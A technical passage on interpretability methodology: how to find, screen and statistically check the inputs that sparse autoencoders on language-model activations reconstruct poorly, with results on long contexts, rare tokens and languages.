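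Nobody knows all the blind spots of an ordinary classifier, which makes such methods hard to evaluate. Plumb and colleagues therefore built SpotCheck, a test with planted blind spots. It generates pictures of simple shapes and trains classifiers to detect squares. To plant a blind spot, it mislabels the training pictures that have a chosen combination of properties. The classifiers learned the wrong answer for those combinations and were about 99% accurate elsewhere. Each method returned groups of pictures, and a group counted toward a blind spot if at least 80% of its pictures belonged to that blind spot. The method succeeded if those groups together contained at least 80% of the blind spot's pictures. For a second test, on photographs from the COCO dataset, both thresholds were 50%.

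| Method | Planted blind spots found, shapes | False groups, shapes | Planted blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even the best method missed half of the blind spots in photographs, despite the easier thresholds. All four methods did worse when a classifier had several blind spots, often because they merged two into one group. Most also had more trouble with narrow blind spots, such as elephants with people, than with broad ones, such as zebras. If such a search finds nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that no blind spot exists.

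Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, grouped errors by their cause in the training data instead of by appearance. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test example would change if one retrained the model without a given training example. On this view, two test examples are wrong for the same reason if they depend on the same training examples in the same way. Each test example has one influence value per training example, which is too many to cluster conveniently, so Wang and colleagues compressed these values into a vector of 100 numbers, the influence embedding. The dot product of two embeddings approximates the influence of one example on the other.

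Clustering these embeddings beat Domino on eight of nine combinations of task and data type in tests on 1,235 classifiers with known faults. On a version of SpotCheck, it found 91% of the planted blind spots, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, but 15% of its groups were false, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot. The method can also list the training examples that contributed most to a group's errors. One group from an ImageNet classifier mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks, and the most harmful training images all contained a clock hand, which resembles a snake.

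Wang and colleagues also applied the method to text. A classifier that sorted 7,600 news articles into four topics made 475 errors, and the method found nine groups, with 452 articles in total, on which its accuracy was only 3%. In one group, the classifier had labelled all 45 business articles as world news, perhaps because they named countries. These groups contain over 90% of all the errors and almost no correct answers, which is what the zebra example warns about. The reason lies in how the embeddings measure similarity. For a classifier's last layer, and leaving out a rescaling step, the similarity of two examples is

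$$\big[(y-p)\cdot(y'-p')\big]\,(h \cdot h')$$

where $y$ marks the correct class, $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $h$ is the representation of the article. When the classifier is confident and right, $y-p$ is close to zero. Correctly classified articles about business abroad therefore have little similarity to the misclassified ones and can fall into other groups. The 0% accuracy describes the group, and the accuracy on new business articles that name countries could be much higher.

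### Adapting these methods to sparse autoencoders

Much of this design carries over to SAEs. Finding an SAE's errors is easier in one respect, because the correct output is the activation itself. We can therefore compute the exact error on every token without human labels.

The scoring has to change because a reconstruction is never simply right or wrong. The logarithm of the squared error could replace the confidence as PlaneSpot's third coordinate. To rank the groups, the analyst could multiply the number of tokens in each group by how far their average squared error exceeds the pool's. If the pool's average is 10, a group of 2,000 tokens with an average of 30 scores 40,000, and a group of 50 tokens with an average of 200 scores 9,500. The equivalent of working on one class at a time is to cluster the occurrences of one token, or of similar tokens, separately.

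Influence embeddings have a simple counterpart too. With $e$ for the reconstruction error, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the decoder's weights is $-2\,e\,f(x)^{\top}$, so the similarity of two tokens, again without the rescaling, is

$$4\,(e \cdot e')\,\big(f(x) \cdot f(x')\big)$$

Two tokens count as similar when their errors point the same way and the same latents are active on both. The second condition may separate tokens that belong together. For example, if a missing feature occurs in both recipes and legal contracts, the errors may share a direction while the active latents hardly overlap. Clustering the errors alone would keep these tokens in one group.

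An equivalent of SpotCheck for SAEs would create a blind spot, for example by removing all French from an SAE's training text, and then test whether a search finds it. Researchers would also need to check that the SAE has the intended blind spot, because in the COCO test only 65 of 90 classifiers learned all the blind spots that Plumb and colleagues tried to give them.

Later work has applied slice discovery to language models, but using errors other than reconstruction error. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, looked for words that one language model predicts better than another. They represented each of about 80 million words by an embedding of its context plus the probabilities that the two models gave it, and trained an SAE with 3,000 latents on these vectors. The words that activate a latent most strongly form a group, so one word can belong to several groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet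 then described each group and checked the description in a second pass, and the researchers corrected or discarded the descriptions that still failed. One group contained "were" in phrases like "if you were". Replacing the two probabilities with a reconstruction error would turn this into a method for finding and describing blind spots.

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to find members of a slice. A person labels whether the examples it classifies with low confidence belong to the slice, and the classifier is trained on those labels. They tested the method on a dataset of toxic comments, using either activations from Llama-3.1-8B or the codes of an SAE trained on those activations. For comments with the label "disagree", a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy from the activations with 250 labelled examples out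 of about 12,500. A simpler linear classifier did better on SAE codes (83.0% with 1,000 labels) than on activations (81.0% with 3,500). The method would help most after a search has produced a rough group and the analyst wants to find its other members, including those the SAE reconstructs well.

Image researchers have also moved towards naming properties before grouping inputs. *HiBug2* (2025) contrasts methods that cluster the errors and then describe the clusters with methods that tag every input and then look for tags with high error. Tagging first guarantees that each group has a description, but the tags may be inaccurate, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 yes-or-no tags, there are already 1,140 sets of three. *CB-SLICE* (2026) clusters errors by the concepts that a classifier uses to make its predictions. Grouping errors by an SAE's latents would be similar, but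 it can't directly reveal a feature that the SAE has no latent for.

### Screening a large pool

Running every measurement on a large pool of inputs takes a lot of compute, especially for a set of SAEs that covers every layer of a model. A screen is a quick score used to choose inputs for closer study.

The number of active latents is one such score, and computing it requires only the encoder. It doesn't work for TopK SAEs, whose L0 is fixed. Suresh and colleagues combined it with the reconstruction error in what they call an energy score:

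$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median error on the training data and $p_i$ is the fraction of training examples on which latent $i$ is active. The second term gives more weight to rare latents. A latent active on 1% of the training data has a weight of 4.6, and one active on 0.01% has a weight of 9.2. Because the score adds the two terms, an input that the SAE reconstructs well may still score high if it activates rare latents.

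Suresh and colleagues tested how well the energy score separated ordinary stories from copies with typing errors. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a random altered text ranks above a random ordinary one; guessing gives 0.5. With errors in 20% of the words, the energy score had an AUC of 0.82. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average relative to the usual spread in each direction, had an AUC of 0.76, and the entropy of the model's predictions had an AUC of 0.57. With errors in 80% of the words, the energy score and Mahalanobis distance were both nearly perfect. On the lightly altered texts, these two measures were practically uncorrelated, so an analyst would find different candidates with each.

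A screen that does well in such a test can still flag mostly ordinary text, because unusual inputs are rare in a real pool. With a cutoff two standard deviations above the average ordinary score, Suresh and colleagues correctly classified 97.7% of ordinary texts and 99.8% of heavily altered ones. At those rates, screening a million texts of which 1,000 are unusual would flag 998 unusual texts and about 23,000 ordinary ones. A cutoff at three standard deviations correctly classified 99.8% of ordinary texts and 88.6% of heavily altered ones, so it would flag 886 unusual texts and about 2,000 ordinary ones, leaving far less to read.

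For TopK SAEs, an analyst can look at which latents are active instead of how many. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) did this for image classifiers in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. At several layers, they averaged the SAE codes of the training images in each class and compared a new image's code with the average for its predicted class. On a vision transformer, the method's mean AUC over eight sets of images of unfamiliar things was 0.92, compared with 0.89 for the best of seven other methods. Its AUC ranged from 0.73 on the hardest set to 0.99 on handwritten digits. On an older type of network, the method was barely ahead. A language model's input has no predicted class in this sense, so the analyst would need another reference, such as the average code for each kind of document.

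Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, added the directions of a class's most active SAE latents to the activation of a medical image and measured how much the prediction changed. Large changes indicated unusual images. This method beat all the alternatives on retinal scans and tissue samples, but Mahalanobis distance did better (0.84 against 0.80) on a set of digestive-tract images with only 2,400 training examples. The method depends on the quality of the SAE, which is a concern when the SAE itself is being tested.

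Sparsity in the language model's own activations can't substitute for L0. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found that on harder tasks, fewer entries of the final layer's activation carry most of its squared length. This is compatible with L0 rising on unusual text, because L0 counts SAE latents, not entries of the activation. The effect was also clear only in averages over many examples, so it would be little help in picking single inputs.

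A smaller SAE for the same layer can also be used to screen inputs, since its errors tend to fall on the same contexts as a larger one's. However, widening the SAE mainly reduces the part of the error that Engels and colleagues could predict linearly. One could also check whether the SAE's latents meet, on a given batch, the conditions that *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives for the latents of an optimal dictionary.

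Most of these scores measure how unusual an input is, but an SAE may reconstruct an unusual input well or an ordinary one badly. The analyst should also measure the error on a random sample of the inputs the screen did not flag. If that error is as high as the error on the flagged inputs, the screen has not helped locate the failure.

### Natural text and optimised inputs

An analyst could also construct inputs by optimisation, changing a text or an activation step by step to make the reconstruction error as large as possible. These inputs are weaker evidence than natural text, because practically every SAE has some input that it reconstructs poorly. A TopK SAE with 100 active latents can only produce sums of 100 directions and a fixed offset, so most points in a 5,120-dimensional space are far from any possible reconstruction. An optimiser that can change the activation freely will find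 such a point, even if the language model never computes anything like it.

Optimising the text is more restrictive than optimising the activation directly, because the model must produce the activation. But it may yield a string of tokens that nobody would write and on which the language model itself behaves abnormally. Such a string belongs to no slice, and it is the most extreme case of selecting inputs by their error, since the optimiser rejects every candidate that the SAE reconstructs well. A natural slice also includes the inputs that the SAE reconstructs well, and its share of ordinary text indicates how often the failure will matter in practice.

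An analyst can still use optimised inputs to form a hypothesis. If many of them contain long runs of punctuation, the analyst can collect real documents with such runs, pair them with similar documents that have none, and measure the reconstruction error on both.

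## Testing whether a batch shows a real failure

A batch with high error is only a candidate blind spot. The error may be high by chance, or something other than the SAE may cause it. Even a real SAE failure may not change the language model's predictions. It makes sense to rule out chance first, because a pattern that disappears on new text needs no further explanation.

### Is it chance?

Suppose an analyst divides some text into 1,000 slices of 25 tokens each, and the SAE in fact handles all of them equally well. In every slice, the tokens' errors have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10. (Each error here is the squared error divided by the corpus variance, so the mean is an FVU.) The average of 25 such tokens has a standard error, meaning its typical distance from the true mean, of $0.10/\sqrt{25} = 0.02$. If these averages follow a bell curve, the largest of 1,000 lies about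 3.24 standard errors above the mean:

$$0.10 + 3.24 \times 0.02 \approx 0.165$$

The worst slice therefore appears to have an error 65% above the average. Its ordinary 95% confidence interval, 0.126 to 0.204, excludes the true value. If the analyst collects 2,500 new tokens that fit the slice's description, the standard error falls to 0.002, and the new average will almost certainly lie between 0.094 and 0.106.

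Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared several corrections for it in simulated marketing experiments. The uncorrected estimate did best when the real differences were large, and cross-fitting did best when they were small. Cross-fitting chooses the winner on one part of the data, estimates its value on another, then swaps the parts and averages the results. Text is usually easy to get, so a fresh sample is the simplest remedy for an SAE. For a language with very few documents, an analyst could instead use the method that Zrnic and Fithian (2024) propose in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*. It gives valid intervals for the winner from the original data, even when the candidates depend on one another.

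*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) measured how often suspected blind spots in an image model pass this kind of check. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs on which an object detector did badly. The students described what each group had in common, and the researchers gathered up to 40 photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the class as a whole. Only 70 of 136 descriptions (51%) passed. The pass rate was 73% for groups found by the Domino algorithm, 49% for groups found by PlaneSpot and 35% for random collections of errors.

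Among the groups from the two algorithms, descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 displayed photographs were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall (60% versus 61%). The three students who saw the same group all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups.

### Correcting for many comparisons

An analyst who can't collect new text for every slice can demand stronger evidence from the original data. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* that eight independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 34% chance of producing at least one. A thousand such tests would produce about 50. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. For 1,000 slices, this raises the cutoff to 3.89 standard errors above the mean, or an error of 0.178. The typical worst slice,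 with an error of 0.165, no longer reaches the cutoff.

This correction misses most real failures in small slices. In the example, a slice with a true error of 0.15 would pass only about 8% of the time. The correction also assumes a bell curve, but squared errors tend to have a long upper tail. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, which also has a mean equal to its standard deviation, the largest of the 1,000 averages is typically about 0.178 as well. At least one false blind spot would then pass in about 45% of searches, instead of the intended 5%.

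Combining the two methods works better. The analyst picks the 20 worst slices, collects 2,500 new tokens for each, and corrects for 20 tests. The cutoff is then about 0.106, and a slice with a true error of 0.15 would exceed it almost every time. When the analyst does not know in advance how many slices a search will examine, alpha-investing can help. Chung and colleagues' system, Slice Finder, uses this method. The search starts with an allowance of error probability. Each test uses part of the allowance, and each discovery restores some of it.

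With a lot of text, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Chung and colleagues therefore also require a minimum effect size,

$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\mu_S - \mu_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the error in the slice $S$ and in the remaining data $S'$. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Suppose the errors average 0.102 on a slice and 0.100 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.10 and 100,000 tokens on each side. The difference is 4.5 times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real, but the effect size is only 0.02.

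### Resampling by document

The calculations so far treat tokens as independent, but neighbouring tokens are not. If a document has an odd format, the SAE may reconstruct all its tokens poorly, so a thousand tokens from that document are much less informative than a thousand from different documents.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the correction for tests of language models in which several questions share a passage. With documents in place of passages, and for a large sample, it amounts to

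$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 \approx \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c} T_c^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and $T_c$ is the sum of the differences between each token's error in document $c$ and the overall mean error. Differences of opposite sign cancel, so $T_c^2$ is large when errors in the same document tend to lie on the same side of the mean. On one reading test, Miller found a corrected standard error three times the ordinary one.

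The effect can be even larger for tokens. Suppose the fresh sample of 2,500 tokens contains 100 tokens from each of 25 documents, and the errors of any two tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.2. The squared standard error then grows by a factor of $1 + 99 \times 0.2 = 20.8$, and the standard error rises from 0.002 to 0.009. The sample gives about as much precision as 120 independent tokens. Taking 10 tokens from each of 250 documents would reduce the standard error to 0.0033 at the same sample size.

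FVU is a ratio of two averages, so a bootstrap is more convenient than a formula. From a batch of 250 documents, the analyst draws 250 at random, allowing repeats, and computes the FVU of all their tokens together. The analyst repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. The draws use whole documents because drawing single tokens would treat them as independent. For the same reason, the fresh sample should contain none of the documents from the original search, and copies of one text should count as one document. *evalci* (2026), a software library for language model evaluations, implements clustered standard errors, the bootstrap and corrections for multiple tests.

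For translated sentences, the analyst should compute the difference in error within each English-French pair and average the differences. If the English and French averages each have a standard error of 0.3 and the errors within pairs have a correlation of 0.5, the average difference has a standard error of 0.30. Treating the two batches as unrelated would give 0.42.

### Is it the SAE's failure?

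A difference that holds up on new documents can still come from something that is only correlated with the slice's property. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) searched chest X-rays for groups on which a model did badly at detecting enlarged hearts. The model's accuracy in the 15 groups ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, and in 11 of them it differed significantly from the accuracy on all other images. However, the share of patients with the condition ranged from 8% to 61%, and the model recognised healthy hearts more reliably than enlarged ones, so accuracy would vary between groups even if the model recognised each kind of heart equally well in every group. AUC, which does not depend on how common the condition is, differed significantly in only one group, though the model did still miss more cases in some groups than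 in others.

For an SAE, a token's position in the text can be a similar confounder. Suppose the squared error averages 9 on tokens before position 200 and 12.5 on later ones, in every kind of text. If 80% of the tokens in a batch of computer code and 20% of those in the control come from later positions, the average error is 11.8 for the code and 9.7 for the control. Matching the positions, as with the French sentences, removes the difference.

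An analyst also needs to check the length of the activations, because an activation that is twice as long has four times the squared error at the same relative error. Engels and colleagues found that *Gemma Scope* reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, and this shortfall adds more squared error when the activation is long. The analyst can compare tokens whose activations have similar lengths, or divide each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation.

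A third control is the language model's prediction loss. If a batch contains unusually unpredictable text, the analyst can compare its tokens with equally unpredictable tokens from ordinary text. If the error gap disappears, the blind spot may be for unpredictable text in general. But matching on loss can also hide part of a real failure. For example, a model trained mainly on English may predict French poorly because of the same unfamiliar material that the SAE reconstructs poorly. The analyst should therefore report the gap both with and without this control.

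These variables seem to explain only part of the error. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the size of the error in wide SAEs for Gemma 2 9B from the token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length or the model's loss. All four predicted it much less accurately than the full activation did, especially in later layers, except that the token's identity was the better predictor in the first few layers. An apparent blind spot in an early layer may therefore reflect only which tokens the slice contains.

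### Comparing several dictionaries and a simple baseline

SAE training starts from random weights, so a failure could be specific to one training run. The analyst can check this by scoring the batch with SAEs trained from several random seeds. Large disagreements between seeds seem unlikely on most text. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the latents that change from seed to seed are mostly rare ones for surface patterns in the text, and that removing many of them affects reconstruction less than removing far fewer stable ones. Seeds could disagree more on a slice that depends on these rare patterns, such as text in an unusual file format.

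*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* finds that reconstruction can stop improving while the dictionaries still differ, so equal errors across seeds do not show that the SAEs have learned the same latents. The paper also warns against treating comparisons between pairs of seeds as independent. For example, the ten pairs formed from five seeds come from only five training runs.

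A wider SAE is a weaker check than it may seem, since larger SAEs tend to do badly on the same contexts as smaller ones. Agreement between widths shows that the failure belongs to more than one SAE. It doesn't show whether the cause lies in the SAE design, the training text or the activations themselves. (Retraining on the missing kind of text tests the second of these.)

Principal components provide a comparison that involves no SAE. The analyst finds the directions along which the activations of the training text vary most, keeps as many as the SAE has active latents, and reconstructs each activation from these alone. This method will usually have a higher error than the SAE, because it uses the same directions for every token. What matters is how much each method's error grows on the batch. In an invented example, the SAE's FVU rises from 0.10 on the control to 0.30 on the batch:

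| FVU from principal components, control | FVU from principal components, batch | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.42 | The difficulty is specific to the SAE |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | The batch's activations lie in directions that were minor in the training text |

In the second case the SAE still fails on the batch, but so would other methods fitted to the same text.

Another baseline is an SAE with some of its parts fixed at random values. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that such SAEs came close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. For example, they scored 0.87 on the interpretability of their latents, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. If an SAE with random decoder directions shows the same gap between batch and control, the gap probably has little to do with the directions the trained SAE learned.

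### Does it matter to the network?

To test whether an error matters to the language model, the analyst replaces the original activations with the reconstruction and measures the KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions. The result needs a reference point, because any large enough error will change the predictions.

In 2024 Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors with random errors of the same size. He took public SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream and ran the model on 2 million tokens. One layer at a time, he replaced each activation with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer, and increased the prediction loss two to four times as much.

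Gurnee then tried other replacements to find the reason.

| Replacement | Effect on the predictions |
|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction | 2.2 to 4.5 times that of a random point |
| Reconstruction lengthened to match the original activation | Slightly larger still |
| Random vector with the same cosine similarity to the original | About the same as a random point |
| Original activation shortened to match the reconstruction | Almost none |

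The last row rules out the reconstruction's shorter length as the cause, which leaves its direction. The SAE might also have made related errors on neighbouring tokens, which would add up, whereas random errors would partly cancel. To test this, Gurnee replaced only the 32nd token's activation and measured the effect on the tokens after it. The overall effect was smaller, but the reconstruction still changed the predictions at the 32nd token more than twice as much as random errors did.

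The gap varied widely between tokens. Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each. Many had an effect typical of the random points, but many had a far larger one. The gap was smaller for SAEs on attention layer outputs, with ratios of 0.9 to 1.7.

He also looked for a pattern in the tokens. The gap at one layer correlated most strongly with the gap at other layers, so some tokens seemed consistently harder than others. Token frequency and the gap were uncorrelated across all tokens, although the 20 tokens with the largest average gap, among those that occurred at least five times, looked rare.

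This is the same selection effect as in the 1,000 slices. An average over five occurrences has a standard error of 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.014 for an average over 5,000. Rare tokens therefore fill both ends of the ranking, and anyone who reads only the top will think there is a blind spot for rare tokens. This result concerns how the errors affect the model's predictions compared with random errors, and doesn't show whether rare tokens have a larger squared error.

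### Replies to Gurnee's study

Gurnee himself suggested that random points might be an unfair reference, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If a model with 1,000 dimensions used only 500 of them, about half of a random error's squared length would lie in directions the model doesn't use. Much less of an SAE's error would lie in those directions, because that error is the difference between an activation and an approximation of it.

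Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this with a reference made from the model's own activations. They took two activations $x_1$ and $x_2$ from unrelated text and used the direction of their difference. If activations are sums of features, then

$$x_1 - x_2 \approx \sum_i \big[f_i(x_1) - f_i(x_2)\big]\,d_i$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. The offset common to all activations cancels, so the reference error is a mixture of feature directions. Earlier work had used the direction from the original activation towards another one. That also subtracts the original activation, which has a strong effect of its own, so it made the reference errors look too harmful.

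With the new reference, errors of equal size changed the predictions about as much as SAE reconstructions did. At layer 6, the two effects were nearly equal for SAEs of different sparsity, but they still differed considerably at other layers. Engels and colleagues later summarised the replies as showing that the anomaly disappears, which is somewhat too strong. Most of it came from the choice of reference, but why it varies by layer is still unexplained. In Engels and colleagues' own experiments on Gemma 2 9B, the linearly predictable part of the error and the remainder each raised the prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size, which fits the milder view of SAE errors.

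Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) provide further evidence that the reference should resemble real activations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, they pushed an early activation step by step towards various targets and recorded when the final layer changed fastest. The fastest change came after an average of 41 steps when the target was another real activation, 52 when it was a random point with the same overall statistics, and 50 when it was a combination of SAE latents about as rare as those in the original activation. Also matching the angles between the latents reduced the last figure to 43.

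Gurnee's result can also be explained in a way that is favourable to SAEs. If a network suppresses small amounts of noise on every feature, it will mostly remove an error spread thinly over thousands of features, but not an equally large error concentrated on a few. An SAE that found the right directions but misjudged their strengths would make concentrated errors.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this kind of noise suppression. They pushed early activations along pairs of directions, separately and in combination, until the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold. They summarised the results with an exponent $p$. After allowing for how sensitive the model is to each direction, an even mixture of the two needs $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times the push that either needs alone, so the pushes are equal when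 $p$ is 2.

For the most active SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B, $p$ averaged 2.28. It was 2.42 for directions that separate contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and this finding held in six models. Principal components, random directions and differences between random activations all gave values between 2.03 and 2.05. The network does seem to respond differently to SAE directions, but an exponent of 2.28 means that a mixture of two latents needs only about 4% more push than a single latent. If the same formula held for an even mixture of 100 latents, it would need about 33% more. Concentrated errors may therefore account for part of what Gurnee saw, though neither percentage translates directly into a ratio of KL divergences.

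### Applying the test to a batch

Gurnee and his critics worked with general text, but an analyst can make the comparison separately for a batch and its control. For each token, the analyst measures the length of the SAE's error, scales the difference between two real activations to that length, and adds the scaled difference to the original activation. Both real activations should come from general text, because subtracting one French activation from another would remove most of what all French text has in common.

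Suppose the SAE's errors give a KL divergence of 0.30 on French text and 0.10 on English, while the reference errors give 0.28 and 0.09. The SAE's errors do more damage on French than on English, but only about as much as other realistic errors of the same size. If the reference errors gave only 0.10 on French, the SAE would be losing something in French that the model relies on heavily, and its squared error would understate the problem.

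The SAE's errors could do more damage on French than on English because they are larger or because the model is more sensitive to errors on French text. Adding reference errors of one fixed length to both batches separates these explanations. If the KL divergence is then the same for French and English, the size of the SAE's errors explains the difference in damage.

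## Which inputs are reconstructed poorly

Researchers have tested SAEs on long documents, rare tokens, foreign languages, conversations and misspelt text. Few of these tests have a matched control, and several measure only the damage to the language model's predictions. The evidence is therefore much stronger for some kinds of input than for others.

### Later positions in a text

The most severe failure involves the SAEs for GPT-2 small that Joseph Bloom released in 2024. Bloom trained them on 128-token pieces of web text. Researchers then ran them on 100,000 tokens from the same collection, but in 1,024-token pieces. The squared error and the number of active latents stayed reasonable up to about position 128. Beyond that point, both rose steeply, as did delta loss.

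This comparison is better controlled than most. The early and late tokens come from the same documents, so they hardly differ in subject or style. Activations at later positions have slightly smaller norms, so a larger norm can't explain their larger error. The test also used squared error without dividing by a variance, which avoids the problem that made long texts look worse than they were for Pythia-160M.

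The error at late positions grows far more in roughly the first four layers than in later ones, and the SAE at the end of the network remains fairly accurate up to about position 200. The same difference appears in the Children's Book Test, in which the model reads 20 sentences and fills in a missing word in the next one. GPT-2 small answered 41.9% of 1,000 questions correctly. With an early-layer SAE spliced in, its accuracy fell to about zero, while later-layer SAEs preserved about two-thirds of the original accuracy. On LAMBADA, a similar test with much shorter passages, the early-layer SAEs hardly lowered the accuracy and the late-layer ones lowered it considerably, so the early-layer SAEs' failure is specific to long text.

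A larger model showed a much milder effect. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on documents cut off after 1,024 tokens, then tested the SAEs on 166 long documents, each cut off after 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the squared error averaged 0.0086, 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. The error had largely stopped growing by the end of the documents.

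Both tests went up to eight times the training length, but one showed a collapse and the other a 12% increase. The ratio of test length to training length is therefore a poor predictor of how badly an SAE will do.

In the Llama result, the error would presumably have increased by more than 12% if L0 had stayed at 50. He and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 50 active latents, then replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold, so that a difficult token could activate more than 50. Late tokens did so, which probably kept the error down. But the long documents came from L-Eval, a collection of tasks about long texts, and were compared with the SAEs' general training text, so part of the 12% may reflect what the documents were about. Comparing the last 1,024 tokens of each document with its first 1,024 would have removed most of the difference in subject matter.

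Even within the first thousand tokens, the error depends on position. Lieberum and colleagues measured this for SAEs with about 131,000 latents in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error was close to zero on the first tokens of a text and rose rapidly over the next few. What happened after that depended on which part of the network the SAE was reconstructing:

- For the residual stream, the error kept rising throughout the text, but more and more slowly.
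- For the output of the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, it was almost flat after about 100 tokens.
- For the output of the MLP layers, which process each token separately, it peaked at around the tenth token and then fell slightly.

The curves looked similar for other layers, dictionary sizes and Gemma 2 models. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention is most useful when there is a lot of earlier text, whereas MLP layers mostly do local processing, such as recognising short phrases. Delta loss was too noisy to show a clear trend, although it also seemed slightly lower on the first few tokens.

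### Rare tokens

*Tokenized SAEs* examined how reconstruction error varies with token frequency, using the same GPT-2 SAEs that fail on long texts. The researchers gave GPT-2 a start-of-text marker followed by one token and measured the squared error on that token in layers 5, 8 and 11. Tokens that occurred more often in a large collection of web text had lower error. They also activated fewer latents, so their lower error did not come from using more latents.

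Pairs of tokens showed a weaker version of the same trend. *Tokenized SAEs* suggests this is because even a rare pair usually consists of common tokens. If so, an unusual combination of ordinary words should be easier to reconstruct than a single unusual word. An analyst testing rare phrases should therefore check how common the individual words are.

The researchers also estimated that between 35% and 45% of the dictionary's latents mainly reconstructed common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstructed common pairs. Most latents in layer 8 responded to at least one of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. The researchers found the meanings of the rest more interesting.

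If an SAE uses much of its capacity to reconstruct individual tokens, supplying that part separately should help. *Tokenized SAEs* adds a table with one learned vector $v_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + v_t$$

The SAE looks up the current token's vector in a table and adds it to the reconstruction, which leaves the latents to represent what the context contributes. In layer 8 of GPT-2, SAEs with the table reached the same error with about 25% fewer active latents. In Pythia-1.4B, splicing in an ordinary TopK SAE raised the prediction loss by 7.6%, 8.1% and 15.5% at layers 12, 16 and 20. With the table, the increases were 4.5%, 5.5% and 12.1%. These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, so longer training might narrow the gap.

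The improvement supports the idea that individual tokens take up much of an ordinary SAE's capacity. It doesn't show that rare tokens gain the most, because these scores are averages over all tokens.

The frequency test also differs from normal use. It places each token directly after the start marker, where the token has no context and SAEs generally do well. In a real document, context also contributes to the activation, and frequency could have a smaller effect. In Engels and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 9B, the token's identity predicted the error's size well only in the first few layers.

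This result is consistent with Gurnee's finding that frequency was uncorrelated with the gap between SAE errors and random errors, because he compared errors of equal size.

### Languages and subjects

Lieberum and colleagues published the main comparison of subjects and languages, also in 2024. They tested their SAEs on parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources that differs from the SAEs' training data. Delta loss was lowest on a set of mathematics problems from DeepMind and highest on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. They suggest that the mathematics was easy because it is formulaic, and that Europarl was difficult because the SAEs were trained mainly on English text.

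Both explanations are plausible, but delta loss is weak evidence for either, because it also depends on how sensitive the model's predictions are to reconstruction errors. In a formulaic problem, the next token is often nearly certain, so an error that would change a prediction elsewhere may have no effect. The SAEs could therefore have reconstructed the mathematics no better than other text and still had a low delta loss.

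Europarl differs from the other parts of the Pile in subject and style as well as language. But it contains translations of the same speeches, so an analyst could use it to compare languages on matched text. Until someone reports such a comparison for these SAEs, the result is mainly useful for choosing which inputs to investigate.

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2B and three Llama models. They used three kinds of training text for each model: the Pile, FineWeb (web pages), and text the model itself generated from only a start marker. They tested every SAE on all three kinds and on two other datasets, OpenWebText (web pages) and TinyStories (children's stories).

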